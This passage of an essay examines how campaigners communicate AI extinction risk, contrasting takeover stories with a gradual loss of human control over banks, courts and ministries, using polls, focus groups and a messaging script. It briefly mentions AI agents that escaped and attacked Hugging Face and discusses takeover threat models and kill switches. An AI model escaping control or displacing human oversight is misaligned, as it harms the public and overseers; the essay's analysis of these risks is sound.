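These people were reacting to a single sentence that did not explain how extinction would happen. Some evidently imagined a takeover, because they said an AI would need a physical body or asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. Their objections are weaker against a gradual story, in which the machines need no bodies and people can't switch off the systems that supply their food. Such a story may also be more convincing to people who said "not yet". One person pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message.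 Mistakes like that make a robot uprising seem distant, but a bank could still let other software approve its loans.

A gradual story may do worse with people who said other problems matter more, because they already worry about larger versions of its early harms. Someone worried about poverty, for example, has plenty of reasons to worry that have nothing to do with AI. One person thought AI extinction was overblown and was much more afraid of governments using the technology on their own people. That person could probably embrace the part of a gradual story about government abuse but reject the part about extinction.

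These answers are more than three years old, and many depended on what AI could do in 2023. The "not yet" group would probably be smaller today.

### A bank, a court and a ministry

Suppose a campaigner tells a listener that AI will soon make most of the decisions at her bank, the local court and the ministry that pays disability benefits. The campaigner means that people could permanently lose the ability to run these institutions, but the listener may take it to mean that clerks will lose their jobs or that the software will treat some people unfairly. The remedies she prefers will depend on how she interprets the story.

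| Institution | If the problem is jobs | If the problem is bias | If the problem is loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Retrain loan officers or compensate them | Compare refusals across ethnic groups and give every applicant a reason | Keep enough staff who can assess loans without the software, and have them do it regularly |
| Court | Guarantee clerks other public work | Check bail recommendations for unequal error rates, and allow appeals to a judge | Have judges decide some cases before they see the recommendation |
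| Ministry | Offer officials early retirement | Publish wrongful refusals by type of disability | Rehearse running the benefit without the system, and let parliament withdraw it |

Suppose the remedies for jobs and bias work perfectly. The loan officers have found better-paid work, and the software treats every group equally. Ten years later, nobody at the bank knows how to assess a borrower. Judges approve recommendations they can't check, and the minister can't change who receives benefits without asking the system how. The campaigner's warning has come true, even though both of the listener's possible complaints have been answered.

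Reducing bias might even speed this up. If auditors found the software fairer than the judges, the court would have less reason to keep judges who decide cases on their own.

Some remedies serve more than one purpose. The right to appeal to a judge is meant to correct unfair decisions, but it works only if the court keeps judges who are still able to decide cases. Remedies for job loss vary more. Retraining loan officers as nurses protects their incomes but removes their knowledge from the bank. Requiring the bank to let them keep assessing some loans protects both. A union would therefore do little to preserve human control by bargaining for generous redundancy pay, but it might do a great deal, without ever mentioning existential risk, by bargaining for its members to keep making decisions.

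Popular remedies may not preserve control. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) covers a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. A polling firm and an advocacy group that wants strong regulation published the poll. Around three-quarters of respondents supported a guaranteed jobs programme for people laid off because of AI, and about three in five agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. The jobs programme might find work for the loan officer, but it would not require the bank to keep anyone who could do her old job.

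To find out what a listener thinks the story is about, a focus group moderator could ask, "Would you still object if the software were fair and nobody lost any income?" Someone who says no may think the story is about jobs or bias, or may understand that it is about losing control and not mind that, so the moderator would also have to ask why.

### Does the confusion matter?

Trippenbach and colleagues give campaigners a reason to start with ordinary harms even if listeners don't see beyond them. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, insiders mostly decide what happens, and the technology industry has powerful lobbyists. If people become angry about jobs and children, politicians have to respond, and the anger creates what Trippenbach and colleagues call "policy demand" for structural measures that would also reduce the larger risks. They think many people already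 see AI as part of a system that isn't working for them, so campaigners wouldn't have to create the anger from nothing.

The dial tests offer some support for this. In the July round, participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- the US Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks;
- companies would have to report worrying incidents;
- companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
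- the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips;
- states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing;
- citizens would have more say over data centres.

People don't have to fear a catastrophe to support measures that might prevent one. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but accepted specific rules. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials could enforce them, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

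Worry about jobs can also lead people to look to governments. *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready* (Lopez, 2026) describes two focus groups with 12 North Carolina voters in total. One man feared mass unemployment and a generation of students who let AI think for them. He would have liked AI shut down, but thought this unlikely and wanted world leaders to regulate it together. Many of the others agreed with him about regulation. Rich Thau, who moderated the groups, told Lopez that the voters felt they could do little themselves and so hoped politicians would step in. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe were less inclined to look to politics.

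But people who approve of a policy when a moderator describes it may not fight for it, or even think of it themselves. The New York canvasser complained about politicians who concentrate on measures such as banning chatbots from giving medical advice, which do nothing about existential risk. A government could meet the public's demands with rules like these and a jobs programme, then consider the problem of AI solved.

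An alliance between people with different fears could also break down. The canvasser expected a complete halt to AI development would now cause a recession, which would give people who feared for their jobs a reason to oppose the policy that people who feared extinction most wanted.

The sceptical reader compared this to astronomers' concern about "the UFO problem", which was that so many people believed in alien spaceships. UFO enthusiasts who heard about the concern assumed that the astronomers shared their belief. The canvasser answered that enthusiasts and astronomers can still discover that they both want better telescopes.

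The answer works when both sides want the same policy. Takeover stories offer several such policies, because testing, incident reports and a kill switch appeal to people with many different worries about dangerous machines. Such a policy is harder to find for a gradual story. None of the six policies would stop the bank, the court and the ministry from handing their decisions to software that had passed every test. People who care only about jobs and fairness might welcome that software once it was fair and the redundancy pay was good. The confusion therefore matters more for gradual stories than for takeover stories, and most when the technology works well.

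### From present harms to future ones

Engagious recommends a script that draws on everyday concerns but also goes beyond them. It opens with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and lost privacy. Next comes an emerging problem, the attack on Hugging Face. The script then covers future risks, in which people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or dominate others, or AI might become a threat by itself. It ends with the six policies.

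Before the tests, Engagious expected that discussing current worries would give the speaker enough credibility to introduce catastrophic ones. The July groups suggested that this wasn't enough, and that the real incident supplied the missing credibility. Citing a real incident is a sensible way to answer people who say that AI isn't dangerous yet. But Engagious reports no group that heard the incident without the opening about current problems, or heard the same parts in a different order, so the incident might have been just as persuasive alone.

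The sequence also changes the story halfway through. It starts with jobs and dehumanisation, as a gradual story might, but its middle example is about AI agents that escape and attack, and it ends with dangerous people and a dangerous machine. A listener could understand the takeover story well without learning that her bank was part of the problem. The tests therefore support joining present harms to a sudden catastrophe, but they don't show whether the same method works for a gradual one.

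Some people may be ready to think beyond their own jobs. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a spring survey by Chapman University in which AI "harming the political process" ranked third among Americans' fears and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. Fear of AI replacing people at work ranked lower but still in the top 25. The reporter, David Brancaccio, took this as worry about AI's effects on whole systems. Many respondents probably had fake campaign videos in mind, but that is still a worry about an institution.

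A gradual version of the sequence could open with a customer whose bank refuses her a loan and can't explain why. It could end with a country where nobody can overrule the software that runs the banks, courts and ministries. In between, it would need a real institution that had tried to have people resume making a decision it had handed to software, and failed. That example will be harder to find than a cyberattack, because a ministry might not learn that it can't manage without its software until it tries, whereas Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in.
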